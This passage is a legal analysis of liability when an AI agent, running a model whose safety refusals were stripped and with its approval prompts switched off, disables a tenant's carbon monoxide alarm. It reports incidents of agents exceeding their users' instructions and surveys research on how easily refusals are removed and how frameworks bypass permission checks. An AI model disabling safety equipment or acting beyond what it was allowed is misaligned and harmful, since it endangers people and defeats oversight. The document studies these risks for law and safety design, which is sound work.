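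The same evidence is less damaging in New Jersey. The company's best argument is that it could not have prevented the removal of the safety features or reduced the danger, except by not releasing the weights. To answer that, the plaintiff needs an expert who can describe a model whose safety features are harder to remove, or one that is less dangerous without them.

### When the safeguard was bad to begin with

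New York's defence protects a manufacturer only if the product was reasonably safe when sold. In 2004, 16-year-old Jessica Bowers was helping her stepfather dig holes for a fence with a borrowed post hole digger. Her jacket caught in the rotating driveline, and she lost her right arm above the elbow. The digger's owner, a grape farmer named Peter Smith, had removed a plastic shield from that spot after it broke repeatedly. He didn't replace it because he thought it would break again, though a new shield would have cost $40 and taken at most half an hour to fit.

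The jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned 30% of the liability to Smith, 3% to the stepfather and 67% to the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger. Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) upheld the verdict in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*. Plastic Jewel had bypassed a working gate, but Smith had thrown away a shield that no longer worked, and the evidence suggested that its design had caused the failure. The companies knew that the shield could hit the ground in use but never tested whether it could withstand that.

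Judge Smith dissented, calling the majority's reasoning "an exercise in avoiding the obvious". Both sides agreed that an intact shield would have prevented the injury, and the machine carried warnings against running it without one. He thought the jury had blamed the companies because they had more money. His objection has some force, since a plaintiff can nearly always find an expert to say that a broken guard should have been stronger. But without the majority's exception, a manufacturer could fit a guard that was bound to fall off and then blame the first owner who didn't replace it.

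*Hoover* would help a victim if a deployer had weakened the refusals by accident. Suppose a property company trained a model further on old maintenance records to teach it the names of the company's buildings, and the refusals stopped working. If the developer should have expected such training but never tested its effects, the refusals would resemble the plastic shield. The landlord's case is harder to fit into *Hoover* because somebody deliberately removed refusals that were working. Abdus-Salaam made clear that foreseeability remains irrelevant when someone destroys a sound safety feature.

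### A guard made to come off

New York's other exception covers products designed for use without the safeguard. Pablo Lopez was driving a forklift in a warehouse in 1975 when a large roll of paper fell on his head and left him quadriplegic. His employer had removed the overhead guard that came with the forklift. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1985), the New York Appellate Division let the claim go forward because the guard was easy to remove and the forklift was more versatile without it. A jury could therefore decide that driving it without the guard was an intended use.

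New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, agreed in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). It distinguished the case from the hole in Reed-Prentice's gate, citing evidence that the forklift was "purposefully manufactured to permit its use without the safety guard". The court held only that Lopez was entitled to a trial on whether the forklift was reasonably safe.

This exception does not cover every missing safeguard on a forklift. New York Appellate Digest's *Strict Products Liability Cause of Action Against Forklift Manufacturer Properly Dismissed* (2015) describes a case in which the owner had disabled a switch meant to stop the engine when the driver left the seat. The forklift kept running and injured a man, whose strict liability claim against the manufacturer failed. An overhead guard may get in the way of legitimate work, but it is hard to think of a job that needs a forklift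 to keep running with nobody in the seat.

### Are open weights more like the forklift or the gate?

The tenant's best argument under *Lopez* is that the company released the weights so that others could change them. If it had only wanted people to use its model, it could have kept it on its own servers. That versatility is much of what attracts developers to the model. Stripping is also quick, and it is easier to undo than the damage in *Robinson*. The New York Appellate Division stressed that the hole had permanently destroyed the gate's usefulness, whereas the landlord could have downloaded the original model again for free.

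The company can reply that inviting people to adapt a product is different from designing it for use without its safeguards. A manufacturer that sells a bare truck chassis for other firms to build on has not designed the truck to run without brakes. The forklift's guard was a separate part, and the maker meant people to be able to use the machine with it off. Removing a model's refusals means altering the numbers that produce them, which looks much more like cutting the hole in the gate, which Cooke described as "destroying the functional utility of a key safety feature". Even if refusals are easy to remove, Plexiglas is also easy to cut, and that did not help Robinson.

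For an ordinary release, the company has the better argument in New York. *Lopez* depended on evidence of the maker's purpose, and *Robinson* shows that knowing what customers do is not enough. The tenant would have a stronger case if the company had published instructions for removing refusals or promoted stripped versions made by others. *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, a 2005 New York appellate ruling, describes the exception as covering products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature, and such promotion would come close to encouragement. She would need only enough evidence of the company's purpose to get to a jury, not conclusive proof.

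A company may also release a second version of its model that never had refusal training. If the landlord had run that version, nobody would have altered the model, so the company would have no modification defence. The dispute would be about whether releasing such a model was reasonable.

The approval setting is a much clearer case. The volunteers wrote a switch that lets the framework run without asking a person, and the landlord used it. That is very close to *Lopez*, so the volunteers could not rely on the modification defence in New York. The tenant would still need to show that the framework was a product and was not reasonably safe. If the volunteers had provided no switch and the landlord had deleted the approval step from the code, they could invoke *Robinson*.

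New York's approach discourages makers from offering a documented switch for turning off a safeguard, because they are more exposed to liability if they offer one than if users have to remove the safeguard themselves. Yet a safeguard that is switched off is easier to restore than one that is removed, and a switch can be limited to certain actions. New Jersey's approach treats both kinds of maker more alike, because both can predict that some users will get rid of approval prompts.

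### The duty to warn about a missing safeguard

Even if the tenant loses her design claim in New York, she may have another. In 1993 Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant to the United States, lost his right hand and lower forearm while feeding meat into a grinder at a grocery store. He had worked there for a week and had used the machine two or three times. The grinder had come with a guard, but someone had removed it while the store owned the machine, and there was no label instructing users to keep the guard on.

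The trial judge dismissed every claim except failure to warn. On that claim, the jury assigned 5% of the liability to the manufacturer, Hobart, and 95% to the employer. A second jury, which considered only Liriano's own conduct, assigned him a third of the fault. Applying the first split to the remaining two-thirds leaves Hobart with a little over 3% of the total.

The federal appeals court was unsure whether *Robinson* also barred claims about warnings, so it asked the state's highest court. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals answered that *Robinson* does not always bar them. The reasons for not making manufacturers design against later alterations are weaker, or absent, when the only question is whether they should have given a warning. A warning can be useful even if the maker cannot practically stop people from removing the guard.

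In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, Judge Calabresi (1999) then upheld the verdict. Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. Calabresi replied that a warning can also point out a safer alternative. Drivers who can see a mountain learn little from a "steep grade" sign, but they may not know about a flatter road unless the sign directs them to it. A label could likewise have told Liriano that guards existed and that he could ask for one.

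Hobart also argued that Liriano had not proved a label would have changed anything. Judge Calabresi held that when conduct is negligent because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury follows, the defendant must produce evidence that its negligence was not the cause. This rule would help the tenant with one of her hardest problems, proving what her landlord would have done after a warning. The defendants would probably cite Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command despite a prompt.

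*Liriano* does not give every plaintiff a warning claim. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc.* (1999), a New York Appellate Division case, a quarry had cut an opening in a gear cover so that workers could grease the gears without stopping the machine. The court found that *Liriano* did not help the plaintiff because the facts were too different. Warning claims depend heavily on the details, including what the injured person already knew.

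A maker that does give clear warnings can win outright, as Ryobi did against Wilson Hood. Hood bought a Ryobi mitre saw and removed its blade guards the next day because they kept the blade from passing through a thick piece of wood. He left them off and kept working for about twenty minutes, until the blade flew off the saw, severing part of his thumb and gashing his leg. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against removing the guards. Hood had read most of them but said he thought the guards were only there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade.

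In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (1999), Chief Judge Wilkinson applied Maryland law and rejected both of Hood's claims. The warnings did not have to describe every way an unguarded saw could injure someone, since longer labels are harder to read and people may ignore them. The design claim failed because Hood had altered the saw in violation of clear warnings, and Maryland does not require a maker to predict that. Wilkinson added that warnings don't excuse every bad design. For example, a maker cannot leave off a blade guard and merely tell people to keep their hands away.

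*Hood* is weaker authority against the tenant than it first appears. Hood read the warnings, removed the guards himself and was the person injured, whereas the tenant had no say in removing the safeguards. Wilkinson also relied on evidence that the vast majority of buyers left the guards on. Hood could identify only one similar accident, some fifteen years old, among thousands of saws sold. Users of agents, however, often bypass approval prompts and download models stripped of their safety features. If a large share of users are known to dismiss the framework's warning, its maintainers will struggle to argue that they expected people to obey it.

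Sharkey would extend the duty to warn to AI developers that learn of dangerous changes after release. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that, by analogy, the developer of an image generator may owe warnings or safeguards once it learns that users are retraining the model on images of child sexual abuse. The analogy is weaker for the landlord's model. *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the Court limited the duty to products that *require* the dangerous part, as the turbines did. A model does not need its refusals removed in order to work.

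Users of stripped models are also harder to warn. Hobart could have fixed a label to the grinder, where Liriano would have seen it whether or not the guard was on. A model developer can put a warning on its download page and in the files that accompany the weights, but whoever strips the model can delete those files and post the altered copy elsewhere. If the landlord downloaded that copy, he may never have seen the developer's warning. The volunteers can reach him more easily, because their framework can show a warning when he turns approval off. By Calabresi's reasoning, that warning should also offer him a safer way to get the work done, such as leaving approval on for alarms and switching it off only for paperwork.

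## Is a safeguard that is easy to remove a design defect?

Suppose the poisoned tenant sues the model developer in New Jersey, where a predictable alteration does not by itself protect the maker. She still has to prove that the design was defective when the company released it. The company will point out that its model refused dangerous requests and would have refused this one if no one had altered it. The tenant will answer that the design was defective because anyone could remove the refusals in minutes, just as a machine would be defective if its guard were held on with tape.

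### Two tests

American courts use two main tests to judge designs. Under the *consumer expectations* test, which grew out of the 1965 restatement, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a kettle whose handle melts, because anyone can see without an expert that this shouldn't happen. It is harder to apply to the landlord's model, since few people know how hard a refusal should be to remove. The landlord, who was the consumer here, may even have picked a stripped copy because it refused nothing. The tenant would do better if the court considered what everyone else expects. Ramakrishnan, who wants courts to let some egregious model behaviour go to a jury without further proof of carelessness, would judge that behaviour by society's expectations rather than consumers'.

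The *risk-utility* test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under the 1998 restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative made the product "not reasonably safe". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* adds that the plaintiff must prove the alternative would have prevented the accident. Roughly, an alternative is reasonable if the harm it would prevent among all users outweighs its cost and any usefulness the product would lose.

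Lawyers disagree about how many courts require the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position for most design claims, while Sharkey doubts that it applies so widely. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook, traces much of the controversy to the fact that the Restatement appears to make the plaintiff prove an alternative design, instead of treating it as one kind of evidence she could use. Florida's highest court rejected the requirement in 2015. In California, a plaintiff who shows that the design caused her injury can shift the burden to the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

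### The claim against the model developer

The tenant needs to show that people could easily remove the refusals, that the company knew this, and that it could have done something safer.

The best evidence on how easily safeguards can be removed comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *TamperBench* tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models and scored each result from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. It excluded alterations that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. After the most effective of the remaining alterations, every model scored above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters suggested that size gave no protection. However, *TamperBench* graded written answers, not actions, so the tenant's expert would still have to test how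 the landlord's model treats alarms.

It is easy to prove that developers know their safeguards can be easily removed, because they write about the problem themselves. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote a guide to managing the risks of such models. The guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), states that safety training "can be undone with a small number of harmful training examples". A plaintiff suing a developer that helped write such a statement can show it to the jury as evidence of that knowledge.

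A company may also have to explain why it never tested what harmful retraining could do to its model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors whose developer had reported running such a test before release. Other developers can argue that they followed industry custom, but OpenAI's example makes it hard for them to claim that the test was impossible.

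A test is not a safer design, though, and the third step is where the tenant's case gets difficult.

### Refusals that resist retraining

The most direct alternative is to train the model so that its refusals survive later alteration. Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened this way. The most resistant version reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves, and none withstood full-strength alteration.

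The methods did better against weaker attempts. When a model was briefly retrained on examples of which only 2% were harmful, one carefully tuned method cut its score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help someone hurt after a property company accidentally weakened a model's refusals, but it does little for the tenant, whose landlord ran a model that somebody had deliberately stripped of its safeguards.

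A court should be wary of relying on a safeguard's inventors to testify about how hard it is to remove. Hossain and colleagues note that papers proposing these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers report that the best withstand several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of expert opinion, also gives a figure of several hundred.

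Making a safeguard harder, but not impossible, to remove also helps less than it seems to. Most landlords will give up if removal takes a week instead of ten minutes, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model and post the result for everyone else to download. A safeguard that is harder to remove would therefore help the tenant only if her landlord stripped the model himself.

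### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can instead keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without documents that might relate to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models still knew little of the missing material after 10,000 steps of retraining on it, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

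In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model scored near chance on medical exam questions and lost nothing noticeable elsewhere. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which eases a worry raised about gpt-oss, that a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject cannot recognise malicious requests about it. The largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, but the effect of filtering grew with model size.

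These results are much better than those hardening has produced, and a plaintiff injured by a biological attack would use them. The defence would cite *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), in which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that the apparent resistance of O'Brien's models may be an artefact and not a lasting effect of the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use dangerous information once somebody supplied it, which matters for agents because many of them can search the web.

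Filtering also has a drawback even when it works perfectly, because a model with no knowledge of virology is no use to a virologist. Filtering would not have helped the tenant, because knowing how to switch off an alarm is not hazardous in itself. A building manager's agent needs that knowledge when an alarm is faulty.

### Keeping the weights back

Outsiders can't directly alter a model's weights if the company keeps them to itself. Ramakrishnan writes that a provider running a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, check who is asking for sensitive capabilities, and cut off a customer. If it lets customers retrain the model through its service, it can look for attempts to remove the refusals. He calls these measures "decidedly imperfect", but they would probably have kept the landlord from running a copy of this particular model with the refusals removed.

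The company will reply that a hosted service is a different product, not a safer design of the same one. The restatement's comments include a useful example, a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If a court compares it with toy guns generally, one that fires softer pellets is an obvious alternative. But if the court accepts that buyers care enough about the realism of hard pellets that the gun should be compared only with others that fire them, no safer alternative exists.

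Whether an easily removed safeguard is a design defect depends on whether people want open weights for good reasons, and many do. Tse and colleagues list several. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, a village without reliable internet can run the model offline, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it for themselves. Researchers can also inspect the model without the developer's permission. A hosted service provides some of these benefits in part and others not at all, so for most ordinary models, the developer should win the argument over whether the design is defective.

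The developer might lose if the model were extremely dangerous. The same comment in the restatement notes that several courts have suggested condemning a design, even without any alternative, if it combines great danger with little social value. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon might qualify, but a general-purpose model that also runs buildings would not. Critics wanted the restatement to go further, and *Design Defects Under the Proposed Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third)*, a judge's defence of the rule, concedes that the comments may not fully answer the objection about egregiously unsafe products.

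The tenant could also claim that the release was negligent. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is unreasonably large, and he cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Negligence also covers a developer that released weights with no commercial motive, to which product liability almost certainly does not apply. A negligence claim would spare the tenant the argument about toy guns, but she would face the same difficulty as before because a jury would still weigh the benefits of openness.

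### Releasing in stages

A developer can also let a few people use a model before everyone can download it. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Staged release burdens users little beyond making them wait. It gives the developer a chance to find a serious danger before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. But nobody has measured how much harm staged release prevents, and it does not make refusals harder to remove after the last stage. The tenant would have to prove that testers would have discovered a danger grave enough to stop the release. A finding that the model might disable an alarm if somebody stripped its safeguards would probably not have been enough.

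### Checking actions instead of asking about them

The alternatives so far concern the model, but the landlord's framework had a cruder problem. Its approval setting was either on or off, so a landlord who was tired of prompts could only keep answering all of them or turn them all off.

Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code offers such an option. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle path and warns that users should skip permissions altogether only in isolated environments. Anthropic had already seen agents go further than their users intended, as the landlord's agent did. Its log of these incidents includes one agent that deleted remote branches of a code project after misreading an instruction and another that tried to change a live database.

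In the experiment with paid testers, the check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the humans did, and according to the software site Hyrax, its performance held steady as sessions grew longer. It did somewhat worse on real incidents. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's own figures, reports that the check missed 17% of real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

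Even with those misses, the figures strongly help the tenant. She must show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented her injury, so she can rely on a check that works about five times in six but not on a human who catches one command in seven. The main weakness in her evidence is that the check runs on Anthropic's servers and reviews programmers' work. A free framework would need another model to do the reviewing, and somebody would have to pay for it. That model would also have to treat a carbon monoxide alarm differently from other sources of alerts.

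The loss in usefulness looks modest. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts included a blocked action, and some of those blocks were presumably correct. The report is a customer story, so it is not a neutral source.

Anthropic's data also suggests a cheaper design, in which users review an agent's plan before it starts work instead of approving each action separately. Hyrax notes that users approve nearly every individual prompt but reject 39% of plans. They may reject plans because they want the job done differently, so the figure doesn't prove that they would notice a danger. Still, a landlord who ignores forty separate prompts might read a short plan that included "disable the carbon monoxide alarm" and "delete the supplier's records".

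The tenant could perhaps use some of this against the model developer if the company could have published a separate reviewing model alongside the weights. Removing the main model's safeguards would leave the reviewer intact. Tse and colleagues say that anyone with the weights can easily bypass such add-ons, but that they still help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. Her case would be stronger if the company already ran a reviewer on its own hosted service. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), writing as defence lawyers in *USA Trends and Developments*, warn that jurors respond to comparisons between what a company shipped and what was feasible. They expect plaintiffs to say, "They didn't have to design it this way." The company would answer that the landlord might never have installed the reviewer, particularly if he got his copy from a stranger.

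### Do these claims punish the wrong companies?

Developers can also correctly reply, more broadly, that no known method fully prevents people from altering released weights. This does not settle the case, because the restatement asks whether an alternative would have reduced or avoided the risk. Seat belts are a reasonable design even though some people die wearing them. The reply works against the tenant on the narrower ground that the partial methods would probably not have prevented her injury.

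Developers can also argue that adaptability is itself a benefit. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that the original developer seldom has the time or specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every use, and that making it responsible for later changes may lead it to forbid too many of them. Hospitals that teach a model their terminology have no need to remove its refusals, but developers cannot yet reliably permit the first change and prevent the second. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless retraining can weaken refusals. Until developers can separate the two, a jury has to weigh all the benefits of adaptability against all its dangers.

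One objection to strict liability is that it may penalise companies for building safeguards. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. If a toaster's spring releases after two minutes as designed, the toaster has not departed from its design, even if the toast burns. But a developer who trains a model never to disable safety equipment intends the safe outcome itself, so every failure is a departure that makes the developer liable. A competitor that never trained its model to do this would not be liable on the same ground.

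This is a problem when an intact model fails, and courts could avoid it by asking whether the safeguard performed worse than people had reason to expect. It matters much less in the landlord's case, because the original refusals worked as the company intended until somebody removed them. A company that responded by building no refusals would also make the next plaintiff's case easier to prove, because her expert could cite other companies' refusals as the reasonable alternative.

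Liability does more damage to the incentive to investigate. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that studies its model's dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to prove causation or seek punitive damages. OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss were useful, but a cautious lawyer might have advised against them. Ramakrishnan doubts that stricter liability would fix this problem and thinks it might make it worse. Courts can help a little by treating serious testing as evidence of care, and by giving little weight to a company's claim that it didn't know about a danger it never looked for.

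### The landlord's model, open and closed

On the evidence available at the end of 2026, the tenant's design claim against the company that released the weights would probably fail, even in New Jersey. She can prove that the safeguards were easy to strip and that the company knew it. But hardened refusals can still be stripped out, filtering removes the wrong kind of knowledge, and a staged release would still have let the landlord download the weights. Withholding the weights would have stopped him from using this model, but a court may call that a different product. The company could also argue that he would have found another stripped model. That argument deserves some suspicion, because every maker with an equally dangerous competitor could use it.

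Now suppose the landlord had removed a closed model's refusals by retraining it through the provider's service. The tenant could name several safer designs that wouldn't change what the product is. The provider could have tested the retrained model before letting it act, added a filter that customers cannot remove, or suspended the account when the refusals disappeared. The provider's records might even show that it noticed the refusals were gone.

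Design-defect law gives a developer some reason to choose the release that it can control least. If the developer keeps control, the plaintiff can propose more alternative designs that would have been safer, and she has more records to prove her case with. A developer that publishes its weights can truthfully say that it had no good way to stop what happened after release. Ramakrishnan notes a similar problem with proof after a cyberattack, where victims may struggle to show which open model the attacker used, though they could have identified a hosted model from the provider's logs. Negligence law can correct for this incentive, but only if courts are willing to ask whether the company should have published the weights at all.

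## What do the maintainers of an agent framework answer for?

The volunteers in the hypothetical case wrote the software that let a model act and the setting that let the landlord stop reviewing its actions, but they never trained a model. A claim against them would concern their own choices, mainly about when the agent needs the user's approval and how it behaves by default.

### What a framework decides

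An agent framework determines whether a command requested by the model runs. OpenClaw is free software for running an agent on one's own computer and instructing it through chat apps. Its *Policy as code* separates three decisions: where tools run, which tools the agent has, and whether a person must approve a command before it runs. Tools can run directly on the user's machine or in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do less damage.

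These controls are ordinary code, so they still work if somebody has stripped the model's safety features. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only affect what the model tries to do. The controls can be narrower than they look. OpenClaw, for example, blocks tools by name, so an agent denied its file-writing tool can still change files through the command line.

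### Two unsupervised modes

Users must turn on Claude Code's unsupervised mode, *bypassPermissions*, when they launch the program, for example with the flag "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic's *Permission modes* tells users to run the mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. The first time, users must accept responsibility for what the agent does in a dialog, or the program closes. On Linux and macOS, the mode will not start with full administrator powers outside a recognised sandbox. A company's administrators can block it for everyone in the company.

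Even then, Claude Code still stops recognised attempts to delete the user's home folder, unless the user sets a further variable whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY". The warning is weakened because a user who accepts it once does not normally see it again. A user who changes no settings gets the automatic check instead, at least in ordinary interactive sessions.

OpenClaw, by contrast, lets commands run on the user's real machine without approval by default, according to its *Exec approvals*. The maintainers call this "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). Commands in a sandbox are blocked by default. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends the no-approval default as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", on the assumption that one trusted person operates the agent. Users who want approval prompts can choose the "cautious" preset.

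The maintainers themselves have doubts about this default. In OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, they called running without prompts "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduced automatic review as an option, but they did not change the default. They are stricter about outsiders. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a regular installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat channels an unknown sender receives a pairing code and the agent does not act on the message.

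One framework can also switch off another's safeguards. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how OpenClaw launched Claude Code in bypass mode whenever OpenClaw's own approvals were off. OpenClaw now starts Claude Code in its default mode and applies its own policy on top. A victim injured under the old setup would have had good reason to sue OpenClaw's maintainers rather than Anthropic.

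### Who is in the business of distributing software?

Strict product liability applies only to businesses. Cantu's *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* reproduces the 1965 rule, which covers a seller "engaged in the business of selling such a product". The 1998 version, quoted in Open Casebook, adds businesses that distribute products without selling them. Neither version covers occasional sellers. In *Wireman v. Keneco Distributors, Inc*, the Ohio court explained that the law puts the cost of accidents on those who launch products into the marketplace, a description that hardly fits a programmer who posts free code in their spare time.

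However, the 1998 restatement also covers commercial distributors that give a product away to promote some other business. It would probably cover a company that offers a free framework to sell access to its models.

OpenClaw falls in between. It began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, who now works for OpenAI and still makes the main technical decisions. It has since become a non-profit foundation with full-time staff, volunteer maintainers and corporate donors, including OpenAI. The foundation constantly distributes software to huge numbers of people, so it could not call itself an occasional distributor. But it gives the software away and has no evident business of its own to promote, so the better argument is that strict liability does not apply to it.

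Companies that build on the code cannot use that argument. Microsoft's Scout agents, for instance, use OpenClaw technology. A company that sells a finished product is responsible for defects in all of it, including parts it got for free.

### A sound part in a dangerous machine

A framework is only one part of an agent, and American law has a special rule for suppliers of parts. The case in which Tennessee adopted that rule involved a safeguard that someone other than the supplier had switched off.

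In 1996 McArthur Davis was working on a line of presses at a Sharp microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Each press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. Another company, Orii, had drawn up the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain off. Davis reached through the deactivated light curtain to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

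A federal appeals court asked the state's highest court what Tennessee law said about such suppliers. The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) adopted section 5 of the 1998 restatement, under which a commercial supplier of a component is liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

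Otherwise, the court reasoned, suppliers would have to hire experts to examine machines they had not helped design. The court answered only the question of law and did not decide whether Komatsu was liable.

The rule also limits the duty to warn. The Florida Bar explains that the supplier of a non-defective component generally has no duty to warn about the finished product's dangers unless it substantially participated in integrating the component. The Fifth Circuit describes a case under Texas law in which a trial court applied the rule to an engine maker and held that it owed no duty to people killed in an accident involving a generator.

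The model developer is the party in the landlord's case that looks most like Komatsu. It supplied a component with a working safeguard, and others built a system in which that safeguard was off. Section 5 protects the developer if the original model was sound and the developer took no part in designing the agent. It would lose that protection if it had helped design a defective agent around its model, but not if it had only given technical advice.

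The wording of New Mexico's rule is less favourable to the developer. Under a jury instruction, NMOneSource's *13-1423. Strict products liability; component part*, a supplier can be liable for a component that is unchanged or "in a condition in which it could have been reasonably expected to be used". The tenant would argue that anyone releasing open weights should expect people to use them with the safety features removed.

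Section 5 protects the maintainers less. The approval setting is part of the framework itself, so a defect in the setting's design makes the component defective, and the first branch applies. The rule would protect them only if the tenant complained that the landlord had combined their framework with a stripped model, and they might lose even that protection if they had written special support for stripped models. A court could also treat the framework as the finished product, since it is what the landlord installed, and then the rule would not apply. The outcome is hard to predict. Fischer wrote in 2002 that the cases on when a component supplier must provide a safety feature or a warning "often appear confused and contradictory".

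### Careless work without pay

A person can be liable for negligence without selling anything. In *Glanzer v. Shepard*, a 1922 New York case, Judge Cardozo called it "ancient learning" that a person who acts for free may still have to act carefully. The care required depends partly on how burdensome a precaution is. Volunteer maintainers may not be able to afford to test their framework with every popular model, but they can change a default by editing a line of code.

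The tenant would also have to identify whose carelessness contributed to her injury. The people who designed the switch or approved the default might be responsible, but not a contributor who corrected the spelling in a menu. Employers are generally liable for negligence by employees doing their jobs. A foundation can therefore be liable for its paid staff, and so can a company that assigns employees to a project, as Red Hat and Tencent do for OpenClaw.

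Unpaid contributors may have a further defence. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects volunteers for non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or conscious indifference to other people's safety. It does not protect the organisation itself. OpenClaw may therefore have protected its volunteers by becoming a foundation, while also giving victims a clearer defendant. Nobody has tested whether the Act covers someone who contributes a single change to a project.

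A claim for failure to warn can also rest on negligence. Under section 388 of the 1965 restatement, anyone who supplies a thing for others to use, even as a gift, must take reasonable care to tell them about dangers they are unlikely to notice. The rule was written for physical objects, so the tenant would have to persuade a court to extend it to software. If she did, it would matter where the warning appears. OpenClaw's documentation describes its default accurately, but that only helps users who read it, whereas Claude Code shows a dialog before its dangerous mode will run.

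| Doctrine | Unpaid contributor | Foundation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Almost certainly not liable | Probably not, if it gives the software away | Possibly, if the software is a product and the company distributes it commercially |
| Component-parts rule | Rarely needed | Protects a sound component if strict liability applies | Protects a sound component, but not a defective approval setting |
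| Negligence | Possible, but federal law often protects volunteers for a non-profit | Possible, including for its staff | Possible, including for its staff |
| Failure to warn | Only through negligence | Mainly through negligence | Through negligence or strict liability |

### What "as is" can and cannot do

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a common free software licence that supplies the code "as is" and disclaims the authors' liability for any claim, whether in contract or tort. If an agent wiped the landlord's own accounts, this disclaimer would probably stop him from recovering his loss from the maintainers.

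The licence does not bind the tenant, and neither would a company's terms of use, because two parties cannot sign away a third person's claim. Cozen O'Connor's *Parties to a Products Liability Action* notes that a product liability claim does not depend on a contract with the defendant. Similarly, if the landlord had clicked to accept responsibility in Claude Code's dialog, the click would be useful evidence that he was at fault, but it would not waive any of the tenant's rights.

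The disclaimer might still matter after she wins. A landlord who had paid all her damages could try to recover a share from the maintainers, who would answer that he had agreed not to hold them liable. The heating supplier did not accept the licence either, so its obstacle is still the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

### Three designs for the approval step

The volunteers' framework requires approval by default, and the landlord switched that off. If it had also shown him a clear warning, the maintainers could say that they supplied the safer design and he rejected it. The tenant would have to argue that the switch itself was badly designed, for example because it turned off approval for both alarms and paperwork. She might win if a separate setting for safety equipment would have been easy to add, but this is the hardest of the three designs for her to challenge.

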